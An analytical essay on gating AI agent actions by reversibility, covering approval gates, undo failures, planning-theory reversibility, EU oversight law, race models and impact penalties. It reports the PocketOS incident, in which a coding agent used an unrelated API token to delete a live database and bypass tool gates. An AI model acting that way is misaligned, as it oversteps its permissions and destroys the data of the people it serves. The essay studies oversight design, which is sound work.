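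| Gate | Harmful actions stopped, of 29 | Approvals in 1,209 ordinary runs | Successful ordinary runs with no interruption, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Every change | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Reversibility classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |

The session guard, which tracks what the agent has done earlier, accounts for all eleven extra cases. Once the agent has read any data, the guard reclassifies as R4 any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes fetching a web page, because the agent can hide private data in the address it requests. When the researchers treated fetching a page as ordinary reading, the score fell back to 18. In this test, the classes themselves stopped no more attacks than "approve every change" did.

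The classes didn't reduce the number of approvals either. The gate would have stopped about 22% of the agent's actions in ordinary runs and interrupted about 85% of the successful runs at least once. Saving copies first removed only one of the 1,904 approvals, because hardly any of the actions were edits to private files.

### Undo commands that erased other people's work

The most useful part of the study tests whether named undo commands work. In one test, an agent edited a paragraph and a colleague then edited a different one. Restoring the saved copy of the file erased the colleague's work in all four variants. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

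A worse failure involved Git, a system that records versions of code. The registry places saving a version ("committing") in R1 because one command reverses it. But if a colleague had committed something since, that command removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. If the agent had committed halfway through merging two branches, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.

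In a database test, an agent creates a table, somebody adds a row, and undoing the agent's action deletes both the table and the row. The database then matches its original state, so a check that only compared the two states would report success.

Some labels were too strict. The registry assigns R4 to the tool that changes database rows because each change becomes permanent at once. But when the researchers had saved the old values, they could restore them with a conditional update, which left the row alone if somebody had changed it since. Other labels depended on details that aren't in a tool's name. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and a rich-text editor came back empty in all three. The researchers picked these cases to probe particular claims and ran each on only a few examples, so the tests show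 that simple undo commands can fail, but not how often.

### Reversible in principle but too expensive

Planning theory, which studies how to reach a goal through a sequence of actions, offers a more precise way to describe these classes. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) considers actions with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if every outcome has some way back. It is strongly reversible if a plan exists that is certain to lead back eventually, whatever happens on the way. The paper then adds a limit, k, on the cost of getting back. An action is k-bounded in the weak sense if every outcome has a way back that costs at most k, and in the strong sense if the plan never costs more than k.

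In their example, each step a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning a parcel, which costs 10. The agent tries to put an item in the cart, and either succeeds or finds that the item is no longer available. It can undo either outcome in one step, by removing the item or searching again, so this action is strongly reversible with a budget of 1.

Suppose the agent then places the order and the user wants the item back in the cart:

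- If the parcel hasn't shipped, the agent cancels, searches and adds the item again, at a cost of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.
- If the parcel has shipped, the agent returns it, searches and adds the item again, at a cost of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12.

There is always a way back, but with a budget of 5 the order isn't reversible even in the weak sense. No budget is large enough to make it reversible in the strong sense, because the item may become unavailable each time the agent tries to add it, and every further attempt costs another 2.

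Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking a person before any action without an acceptable strong budget. This rule could be very strict, because their model contains no probabilities. If half the attempts to add the item succeed, the average cost after shipping is 10 + 2/0.5 = 14. If one in ten succeeds, it is 30. The average can therefore be modest even when the worst case has no limit. The definition also requires restoring exactly the earlier state, whereas a buyer who only wants the money back would stop after returning the item, at a cost of 10.

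The distinction can matter a great deal in practice. Among 1,871 actions from standard planning problems, the method certified 900 as weakly reversible. It found a strong budget for 383 of them, but only plans that are certain to succeed with no limit on their cost for another 506. All but two of the 506 came from a single problem. Another 158 actions were irreversible, and the tests left 813 undecided.

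The paper also gives a formal reason for saving a copy first. If an action overwrites a value regardless of what it was, different starting values lead to the same result, so no single undo procedure is guaranteed to restore the original, whatever the budget.

### From reversibility to a level of automation

Besides reversibility, which it ranks first, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* has four criteria for automating actions in software security: the severity of a mistake, how urgent the action is, whether an independent check can verify the result, and whether an attacker could influence the inputs. Together the five determine the highest permitted level:

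- Full autonomy requires fast, automatic undo, low severity, a strong independent check and little exposure to attackers. Sorting security alerts qualifies.
- Bounded autonomy lets the agent act within limits that a person has set in advance, with checks on a sample afterwards. Blocking a suspicious source qualifies if the block expires automatically.
- Approval of each action is necessary when a mistake would be severe or hard to undo and there is time for a proper review. Disconnecting a live server falls here unless the firm has tested automatic restoration, in which case bounded autonomy is enough.
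- Where no good independent check exists and the action is severe or exposed to attackers, the agent may only advise.

Only people may change the limits. If an action falls outside the limits and is too urgent for review, the agent may not take it.

One of the paper's rules contradicts its definition of bounded autonomy. The rule allows bounded autonomy for an urgent action that is easy to undo or easy to verify, so an irreversible action with a good independent check would qualify. But the definition covers only reversible actions. The definition should take priority, because checking that an action worked as intended doesn't help if the intention was wrong.

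### Company settings and European law

Anthropic's own settings don't follow these classes closely. By default, Claude Code requires approval for every action, and under full automatic approval it requires none, whether or not the action can be undone. Claude adds some selectivity by sometimes stopping to ask for approval before acting, which Anthropic estimates accounts for 11% of the times it stops itself. On the company's API, 80% of tool calls appear to come from agents with some safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appear to have a person involved in some way, and this share falls from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. Anthropic argues that good oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action, but it is too late to intervene after an action that can't be undone.

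Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of actions are irreversible, while the registry places 21% of tools in R4. Both figures may be right, since agents use some tools far more than others and nearly half of Anthropic's sample was software engineering. The difference matters because a gate that stopped only Anthropic's 0.8% would interrupt one action in 125, whereas the gate in the replay interrupted more than one in five.

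According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the human oversight provision of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them "disregard, override or reverse the output of the high-risk AI system" and stop the system in a safe state. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets its start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

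A recommendation is simple to reverse, but the article doesn't explain what reversing a payment that an agent has already made would require. It requires human confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Otherwise, the Act sorts systems by what people use them for, not individual actions by reversibility. A coding agent at a small software firm would probably not count as high-risk.

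### The PocketOS deletion as a test

The deletion of PocketOS's database on 24 April 2026 shows what a gate would have needed to do. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, according to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page. A press report in the AI Incident Database (2026) describes the steps. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It searched the code for a way to do this and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. The token had broad permissions, and the agent deleted the live database with a single call.

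According to Particle News, the backups disappeared too because Railway kept them where the same command could delete them, but Railway later restored the data from off-site disaster backups. The OECD entry on the incident, dated 27 April, still mentions significant data loss. The founder announced the recovery the same day, in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware (2026).

Under the five classes, deleting the volume would have been R4 on the information available beforehand, because the deletion took effect immediately and PocketOS could not restore the data on its own. The off-site copies make it R3 in hindsight, because recovery depended on Railway's staff. The default gate would have required approval for either class. But a firm that knew only that Railway made backups might easily have chosen R1. To avoid that mistake, someone would have had to check where the backups were and try restoring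 one.

A correct label might not have prevented the deletion, because the agent found a token and called Railway's API directly instead of using a deletion tool provided by PocketOS. A gate that classifies tools may receive only a general instruction to run a command, and *Can You Undo It?* doesn't show that its classifier handles arbitrary code and scripts reliably. The firm could place all commands in R4, but a coding agent runs commands constantly, and users tend to approve frequent requests out of habit.

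Written instructions to the agent could not replace a gate. The founder, posting as lifeof_jer in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reported that when asked to explain itself, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. Railway's 48-hour window for API deletions seems a better remedy than instructions or a gate, because it makes deletions easier to undo, whichever agent or token makes the call.

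### Reversible steps that add up to an irreversible result

If an agent can undo each step from the state that step left behind, it can undo the whole sequence by working backwards from the last step. This takes at most the sum of the resources needed to undo each step. Reversible steps can therefore add up to an irreversible result only if undoing them all takes more resources than are available, if something changes before the undoing starts, or if whoever labeled the steps reversible ignored how they combine.

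Small undo costs can add up to a large one. Suppose the wholesaler's agent can place orders that the firm can cancel for $40 each, and the firm has approved R2 actions that cost up to $100 to undo. Each order is within the limit, but cancelling 500 of them would cost $20,000. A limit on the total cost of undoing the agent's actions in a day or a task would catch this.

Kang and colleagues use a hard gate and also calculate the cumulative loss over a sequence of calls. In their scoring, an exact inverse gets full weight, a compensating action loses some weight for what it can't restore, and an outside effect scores zero. If every call leaves 5% unrecovered, each scores 0.95 and would probably pass a gate applied to one call at a time. But if those losses compound, only about 77% is recoverable after five calls.

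Zhai and colleagues argue that a run of n steps contains on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are difficult or impossible to undo, where ρ is the share of the available tools that are harmless or exactly reversible. This holds only if agents don't favour the safer tools, and the gap between the registry's figures and Anthropic's suggests that they may favour them. Their advice on undoing actions is more useful. When a user changes a request halfway through, they recommend that the agent go back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, and keep the work before it. In 1,008 simulated runs, this gave results as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

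Delay can also make a reversible step permanent. Suppose an agent deletes one volume a day, and each deletion can be undone for 48 hours. If somebody notices after a week, only the last two volumes are recoverable. Other people may also have built on the agent's work by then, as in the Git test.

Labels that are fixed for each tool, whatever the situation, don't capture the effects of combined actions. Reading a customer's record and fetching a web page are both R0 in the registry, but together they can disclose the record. If a firm holds three copies of a file, an agent can delete two without losing anything, but the third deletion is irreversible. A fixed label would treat all three deletions alike, while a classifier that checks which copies remain would stop the third. Anthropic's 0.8% can't include most such cases, because the company judged each action separately and says it can't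 reconstruct how they combine.

### A fixed gate compared with a price

The alternative to a gate is the rule from the off-switch game, under which the system asks only when the answer is worth more than the cost of asking. Here, the answer is worth the expected loss that approval would prevent. Suppose asking takes $5 of a reviewer's time and the reviewer catches every mistake. The figures below are invented.

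| Action | Class | Chance of a mistake | Loss from a mistake | Expected loss | Gate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing an order confirmation | R4 | 1% | $40 | $0.40 | ask | act |
| Deleting the only copy of customer records | R4 | 0.1% | $600,000 | $600 | ask | ask |
| Cancelling a stock order that the firm can place again for $50 | R2, within budget | 2% | $40,000 | $800 | act | ask |
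| Editing a private file after saving a copy | R1 | 5% | $10 | $0.50 | act | act |

The gate treats the email and the customer records alike because nobody can undo either. For 1,000 emails, the gate costs the firm $5,000 and prevents an expected loss of $400. It also lets the cancelled order through, because placing the order again costs only $50 and the class doesn't include the sales lost while the shelves are empty. *Can You Undo It?* accepts this limitation and doesn't offer its classes as a replacement for judging severity. A firm can add severity as a separate criterion, but then it has to estimate losses, which the gate was supposed to make unnecessary.

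The expected loss depends heavily on the estimated chance of a mistake. If the firm thought the chance of wrongly deleting the customer records was 1 in 200,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $3 and the agent would go ahead without asking. Such deletions are too rare for any firm to learn from experience which estimate is right. Before April 2026, PocketOS would presumably have thought it very unlikely that an agent working on a staging task would delete the live database. A gate would have required approval regardless of that estimate.

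A gate is therefore most useful for rare actions with very large losses, and a price for frequent actions with small losses, where the firm's own records provide good estimates. Some of the proposals already combine them. The approved budget for R2 is a simple price, and so is the limit k in planning theory, although both count only the cost of undoing. Shi and DiFranzo would also require more evidence and more independent review for actions that are harder to repair.

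### Evidence that would make the classes reliable

To test the labels, the study suggests having several people independently rate the same tools, using the same evidence and a fixed rule about which effects count. It also proposes live trials that measure completed tasks, approvals and harm. Independent ratings would show whether different firms understand the classes in the same way, which matters if they are to share a registry. But raters could agree and still be wrong, for example if they all assumed that PocketOS's backups were safe.

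Regular recovery drills would be better evidence. A firm could randomly sample actions that its agents had performed and that it had labelled reversible, let other people keep working for a realistic time, and then try to undo those actions on a copy of the system. If 300 drills produced no failures, the firm could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such actions would fail to be undone. Showing that the failure rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 drills without a failure. Sampling actions instead of tools would give the most weight to the tools that agents use most.

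Even a 0.1% failure rate for undos might be too high. Suppose a firm's agents perform 10,000 supposedly reversible actions a day, 1% of them are mistakes, and one undo in 1,000 fails. If mistakes and failed undos are unrelated, the firm will make a mistake it can't undo about once every ten days. But they are probably related, because agents are more likely to make mistakes in unusual situations, where the undo is less likely to have been tested.

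## The case against paying to wait

Approvals, recovery drills and waiting take time in which a sound agent would have been earning money. The earlier calculations counted the wholesaler's lost profit, but they assumed that delay did no other harm and that the firm could still grant the permission afterwards. Sceptics of paying to wait doubt both assumptions. Delay can lead to deaths and can itself close off choices, and a rival may act first.

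### Deaths during a delay

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case that delay does harm. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that AI far more capable than people might cure most of what kills them. He compares launching such a system to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone at once. If x is the chance of failure, launching lengthens the average life when

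(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. The annual death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. Safety work reduces the risk of failure by a fixed percentage each year, equivalent to a continuous rate r. Waiting a little longer makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. These effects balance when the remaining risk has fallen to

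(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People should accept an enormous risk when safety work is slow, because waiting would hardly reduce it. If the work is fast, they should wait until the risk is low, but the wait will be short.

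Some of these answers are sensitive to the model's assumptions. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the model is to launch immediately. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best choice is again to launch immediately.

A later version of the model separates making a system safer from finding out how safe it is. The starting risk is unknown. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the system undergoes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Across eight scenarios, the tests raise expected utility by 0.06% to 3.6%. This gain is the value of the information they provide, and Bostrom attributes its small size partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. The tests bring the average launch forward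 by up to two years in some scenarios and delay it by almost as much in others.

Bostrom thinks waiting can be worthwhile if it comes at the right time. He expects safety work to go fastest just after a system is ready to launch, when researchers can study the real thing. In one scenario, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and then much more slowly. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards the capability and being prepared to pause before full deployment.

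### Whose lives count

The model counts only people already alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores the concern many of these people have for future generations. He adds that nobody should take such a step without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a critic complained that this choice of ethical framework settles the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a position without endorsing it, and the paper says that the analysis doesn't imply any particular policy.

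Suppose we add to the launch-or-never model that people value the survival of later generations as much as F extra years of their own lives, and that those generations will exist unless a launch kills everyone. Launching is then better only if x, the chance that it kills everyone, is below 1,360/(1,400 + F). With F at 1,400 years, the limit falls from 97% to 49%. With F at 14,000, it is about 9%. The objection is therefore strong enough to overturn the 97% figure, but people would still die during a delay, and any fair assessment of waiting has to count those deaths.

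How many people would die waiting for safer AI also depends on what else could save them. Bostrom considers a world in which people become confident that other medical advances will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch might then make sense, since most people alive today could expect to live to see it.

### Irreversible losses on both sides

*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), by the economist Charles Kolstad, compares pollution that stays in the environment with spending on pollution control that nobody can recover. Society might pollute too much and then learn that the damage is severe, or build expensive controls and then learn that the damage is slight. Because neither mistake can be undone, the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back on both pollution and controls.

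Kolstad finds that the permanence of pollution strengthens the case for early control only if people might later want to cut emissions below zero. Otherwise they can make up for excess emissions now by emitting less later. By a similar test, permanence matters when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer may later want fewer copies in circulation than it can achieve.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies the point to precaution in general. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he accepts that regulators should sometimes pay to keep their options open. But he argues that precautions can cause irreversible losses too, so a rule against all irreversible harm would forbid both acting and refusing to act. He also notes that every choice is irreversible in a trivial sense, because nobody can go back in time. Calling a loss irreversible doesn't show how large it is,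 so a regulator has to compare the size of the losses on each side.

Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, give a formula for comparing the two sides. They consider pollution that becomes permanent if the authorities do nothing, so delay is the irreversible choice. For each choice, they calculate the value of later information to someone who has already made that choice. The prospect of learning favours the choice that gives the information more value, by the difference between the two values. If they are equal, the ordinary comparison of expected values gives the right answer.

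The wholesaler can use the same method. Suppose revoking the permission costs it $150,000, and starting one period late costs $75,000 because the agent's supplier charges latecomers more.

| Choice | Worth without learning | Worth with learning | Gain from learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant now | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| Wait, late start free | 30 | 80 | 50 |
| Wait, late start costs 75 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

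If starting late is free, learning adds 30 more to the value of waiting than to the value of granting the permission now, just enough to make the two choices equally good. With the charge, learning adds 20 to either choice, so the waiting premium disappears. The firm should then grant the permission now, which is worth 60 more than waiting whether or not the firm expects to learn anything. If starting late cost 100 or more, the firm would never do it, so information would be worth nothing to a firm that waited, and the prospect of learning would be a reason to grant the permission now.

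### When a rival can move first

The supplier might let the wholesaler start late for free, but a competitor might take the market in the meantime. Economists study this problem with real-option games, in which two firms hold the right to make the same investment and each watches the other. Grenadier's work on property development and Weeds's on research races are the standard examples. *Investment under uncertainty, competition and regulation* (Nguyen Huu, 2018) sets out the basic model.

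Suppose that entering a market costs $100,000, and let V be the present value of having the market to oneself for good. Interest and payout rates are 4% and volatility is 20%, so a firm with no rival should wait until V is twice the cost, as before. If two firms enter, each gets half the market. In thousands of dollars, the reasoning runs backwards from the second firm:

1. The second firm receives only half of V, so it waits until that half is worth 200, when V is 400. Before then, its right to enter is worth V²/1,600.
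2. The first firm has the whole market until the second arrives. Entering is therefore worth V − 100 − V²/800, where the last term is the expected loss from sharing later.
3. Below a V of about 133, both firms would rather be second. Above it, each would rather be first, so one of them enters at 133 to stop the other from doing so.

Competition cuts the threshold from 200 to 133. At 133, a lone firm's right to enter would be worth about 44, but each of the two competitors has a position worth only 11. By racing to enter, the two firms together lose half the option's value.

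The effect gets stronger as the second firm's expected payoff shrinks. If the second firm gets nothing, the first enters as soon as V reaches 100, and the premium for waiting is gone. Even then, neither firm enters at an expected loss. Weeds also found that both firms may hold back instead of racing if volatility and technical risk are high enough.

Most firms that give an agent access to their purchasing system are not in a winner-takes-all contest. A wholesaler that automates a year after its competitors loses some profit but can still automate. For developers of the most advanced models, who may believe that second place is worth very little, pre-emption is a much more serious objection to waiting.

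### Does the cost of ruin cancel out?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that such a race can push developers into deploying at an expected loss. Two states compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The system is safe with probability π and worth V to the winner. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each side D. Deploying costs I, and the loser gets a share S of the prize. The payoffs are

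leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D.

The payoffs for leading and following include the same catastrophe term. When Tan sets the two payoffs equal to find the value at which a state would rather lead than follow, the term cancels and leaves V = I/((1 − 2S)π). The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect this threshold.

Suppose V is 200, I is 100, D is 1,000 and S is 0, all in billions of dollars, and π is 0.8. The leader expects 160 − 200 − 100 = −140, and the follower expects −200. Each side would rather deploy than come second, even though both expect to lose by deploying. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

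The algebra is correct, but it compares leading with following, and a state can follow only if its rival has deployed. If neither side deploys, there is no launch and no catastrophe, and each gets 0. A state that expects its rival to wait would get −140 by deploying and 0 by waiting, so waiting is its best response because of D.

How sure must a state be that its rival is about to deploy before it should move first? Let q be that probability, and suppose for simplicity that the system never gets any safer. Moving first is better when

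(1 − q)(1 − π)D < πV − I.

The catastrophe term disappears only when q is 1. In the example, a state should move first if q is above 0.7, but if D is ten times as large, q has to be above 0.97. A larger shared catastrophe therefore deters any state that isn't already certain its rival will move, and it would deter more strongly if waiting also made the system safer.

Tan openly treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the race has already begun, and cites work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise finds that pausing is a state's best response if a catastrophe would be harmful enough and its rival pauses too. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), each racer's value of delay includes the fall in the hazard of ruin, so the hazard doesn't cancel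 there either. The cancellation describes the end of a race in which both sides have given up on mutual restraint, but it doesn't prove that they had to give up on it.

Tan's model also allows each side to think its own system is safer than its rival's, which may be more troubling. If a state rates its own chance of safety at 80% and its rival's at 70%, coming second is worth −300 instead of −200, and it should move first once q is above 0.47. The states that worry most about a careless rival then have the most reason to hurry, and each side can easily believe the other is the careless one.

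### Cheap patches and costly pivots

Heavy debt, like pressure from rivals, may lead a developer to release at the wrong moment, because its owners and lenders want different things. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) examines this with a model of a single firm that has two kinds of release. The firm can release a patch, such as a fine-tune or a price change, which is cheap and easy to reverse, or a pivot, such as a new base model, which costs more and is harder to reverse.

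In Buhai's model, a firm watches a private measure of its technical standing and reputation, which drifts at random. The firm does nothing while the measure stays inside a band, patches when the measure falls to the lower edge, and pivots when it reaches the upper edge. Each kind of release moves the measure to a fixed target specific to that kind. The firm also controls how often it publishes test results, and it goes quiet shortly before a major release. Buhai offers this as an explanation of the long silences, runs of small updates and occasional big launches by AI companies.

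If the firm defaults on its debt, the new owner can change course, and the cost of doing so limits how much value a badly timed release can destroy. A patch costs almost nothing to reverse at takeover, so debt doesn't change when the firm patches. Debt can distort the timing of a pivot, but the total loss to owners and lenders can't exceed the expected cost of switching out of the least reversible option.

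This gives a financial reason to build releases in reversible steps, which leave less for outside pressure to distort. But the bound covers only the firm's shareholders and lenders, and a badly timed pivot could harm the public by far more than it costs a new owner to undo. The model also has no rival developer, so it can't show whether the bound would hold if developers were racing each other. Buhai proposes ways to test the predictions against release notes and evaluation reports but doesn't carry out the tests.

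### Six weeks at Anthropic

In November 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, chose to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continues.

In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the effect of a delay by one developer. Its median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the delay's length. Sceptics can reasonably cite this as evidence that one developer's waiting gives the world very little extra time.

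It also means the delay does the world very little harm. If dangerous capabilities arrive only 2 or 3 days later, the medical benefits that Bostrom hopes for probably don't arrive much later either. Anthropic loses the most, in revenue and in its position against competitors, and mainly gains six more weeks to work on its own systems. That time could matter a great deal if the first dangerous model is Anthropic's, or if thieves would otherwise have stolen it.

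The benefit of six weeks of safety work depends on when it happens. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the hazard of taking the next step in capability from the hazard of systems that already exist. A pause stops only the first, so it is worth taking if the protection it gives to later development exceeds the danger of waiting. Bostrom's rates give a rough estimate of the benefit. Before the relevant system exists, he assumes that risk falls by 5% or 10% a year, so six weeks would remove about 1% of it at most. Just after the system exists, he assumes a rate of 70% a year, so six weeks would remove about 13%.

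By that measure, a delay before pretraining comes too early to achieve much. Security is an exception, because a company has to protect a model's weights from the moment they exist. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and that pause comes at the stage where Bostrom expects waiting to achieve the most.

Bostrom considers it one of the more attractive kinds of pause when the leading developer slows down and uses up its own lead. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that the current lead, whoever has it, is a few months, so the pause would be short.

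### Who should hold the option

The option to wait may still be valuable. In the example with two firms, the right to enter the market was worth 44 to a single owner but only 22 to the two competitors combined. If they could agree that only one of them would enter, when V reached 200, and share the proceeds, each would hold 22 instead of 11. Competition therefore destroys 22 in value, which is also the most the firms together should pay for an agreement that prevents this loss. By this reasoning, a short delay by one developer is a poor guide to what a joint delay would be worth.

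Tan's own remedies work in this way. If the winner in the AGI example had to give the loser 40% of the prize, neither side would deploy until V reached 625, the value a planner acting for both sides would require. Reliable inspection could also help, because a state that knows its rival can't deploy for a year can use that year for safety work. But Tan warns that inspection may trigger a rush when it reveals that the rival is almost ready, and so recommends combining it with a shared prize.

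Bostrom lists many ways that a government or international pause could go wrong. For example, states could cheat by developing AI in secret, AI work could shift to the military, and hardware could keep improving, so that progress jumps when it resumes. A temporary pause could also become permanent, especially under a strictly enforced global agreement, which would leave no country where development could continue. People who set up a pause to keep their options open would therefore have to build in a way to end it.

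## Whether an impact penalty measures what an option price measures

People who agree that keeping options open is worth some sacrifice still need a way to measure how much an action reduces those options. An option price and an impact penalty both compare what is achievable after the action with what would have been achievable otherwise. Under both, pushing a box into a corner rates worse than pushing it against a wall. But they weigh the lost possibilities differently, and an action can rate well on option price and still carry a large impact penalty.

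Suppose people reveal what they want only after the agent has acted. Let pᵢ be the probability that goal i proves to be what they want, and let Vᵢ be the attainable utility for that goal. Then

option cost = Σ pᵢ × (Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(after the action))

penalty = λ × Σ | Vᵢ(baseline) − Vᵢ(after the action) |.

The designers choose λ and the list of goals in the penalty. (The scaling term in attainable utility preservation is the same for every action in a given state, so we leave it out.)

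The first formula applies to the wholesaler's permission if we treat "the agent is reliable" and "the agent is flawed" as the goals. In the second period, an irrevocable grant loses nothing if the agent is reliable and 250 if it is flawed. The option cost is 0.2 × 250 = 50, the quasi-option value calculated earlier. The absolute changes add up to 250, so the penalty equals the option cost only if λ happens to be 0.2.

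### Three changes to a customer database

Suppose an agent is tidying a firm's customer database before the manager has said what it is for. With probability 0.9 the sales team will use it, and with probability 0.1 the auditors will. As it stands, the database would be worth 20 for either use, in thousands of dollars. The agent could make three changes, and nobody could undo any of them:

- Deleting the phone numbers would cost the sales team 10 and the auditors nothing.
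- Deleting the edit history would cost the auditors 10 and the sales team nothing.
- Merging duplicate records would be worth 10 to the sales team but cost the auditors 10, because it would hide who entered what.

| Change | Sum of absolute changes | Option cost | Cost if the manager never says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete phone numbers | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Delete edit history | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Merge duplicates | 20 | −8 | −9 |

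No value of λ scales the impacts of 10, 10 and 20 to match the option costs of 9, 1 and −8. Suppose each change also saves the firm 2 in running costs. An agent that subtracts the option cost would delete the history, merge the duplicates and keep the phone numbers. An agent with the penalty would make all three changes if λ were below 0.1 and none if it were above 0.2. If λ were between 0.1 and 0.2, it would delete the phone numbers and the history but would not merge the duplicates, even though merging is the only change that helps the likely user.

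The last column assumes that an agent that gets no answer from the manager can prepare the database for only one use, and so prepares it for the sales team. Deleting the phone numbers still lowers expected value by 9, which is therefore an ordinary expected loss unrelated to learning. Deleting the history lowers expected value by 1 only if the manager's answer is still to come. The option cost therefore includes both an ordinary expected loss and a fall in the value of learning, while quasi-option value covers only the learning.

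In a later revision of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues wrote relative reachability and attainable utility as versions of one formula, which applies a function to the change in each attainable value and takes a weighted sum of the results. The option cost fits the same formula, except that the weights are probabilities instead of being equal, and gains offset losses.

### The future-tasks method

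The closest existing method to an option price comes from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. They argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for staying able to do it:

extra reward(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s).

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and Vᵢ(s) is the average of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter relative to the current one.

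The sum is attainable value weighted by probability, so a fall in it is a loss of option value. A NeurIPS reviewer also described the method as a way for an agent to preserve its options. In practice, Krakovna and colleagues made every possible state an equally likely goal. For the box in the four-by-four room, without discounting, this gives the same losses as before, 0.75 for the wall and 0.94 for the corner. If the designers were 90% sure they would want the box in that corner next, and spread the other 10% evenly over the remaining squares, the loss from pushing it there would be only 0.10.

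The method can lead an agent to interfere with other people, as when a penalised agent took a customer's sushi off a conveyor belt. The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can read as "dish on the belt" and "dish eaten". Both states are possible while the dish is on the belt, but once somebody eats it, only "eaten" is. The agent earns more extra reward by keeping the dish uneaten unless F(uneaten) ≤ (1 − γ) × F(eaten), where F is the probability that a state is the next goal. With γ at 0.99, "eaten" would have to be at least 100 times as likely as "uneaten". An uneaten dish does keep more possibilities open, but the agent's reward wrongly leaves out the customer, who wants lunch now. A complete option calculation would count the harm of making the customer wait.

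Krakovna and colleagues solve this by adding an imaginary second agent that follows the baseline. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents could have completed it. If nothing happens by chance, this replaces each Vᵢ with the smaller of the two agents' values, and the paper proves that the extra reward then gives the real agent no reason to interfere. But the agent also stops getting credit for improvements. In the database example, the three changes would receive penalties of 9, 1 and 1, so merging the duplicates would no longer count as a gain.

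In the gridworld tests, the agent without a baseline took the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. Both avoided breaking a vase and trapping a box in a corner. The exact calculation ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. An agent using a neural network approximation caused about one side effect per episode on that puzzle, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

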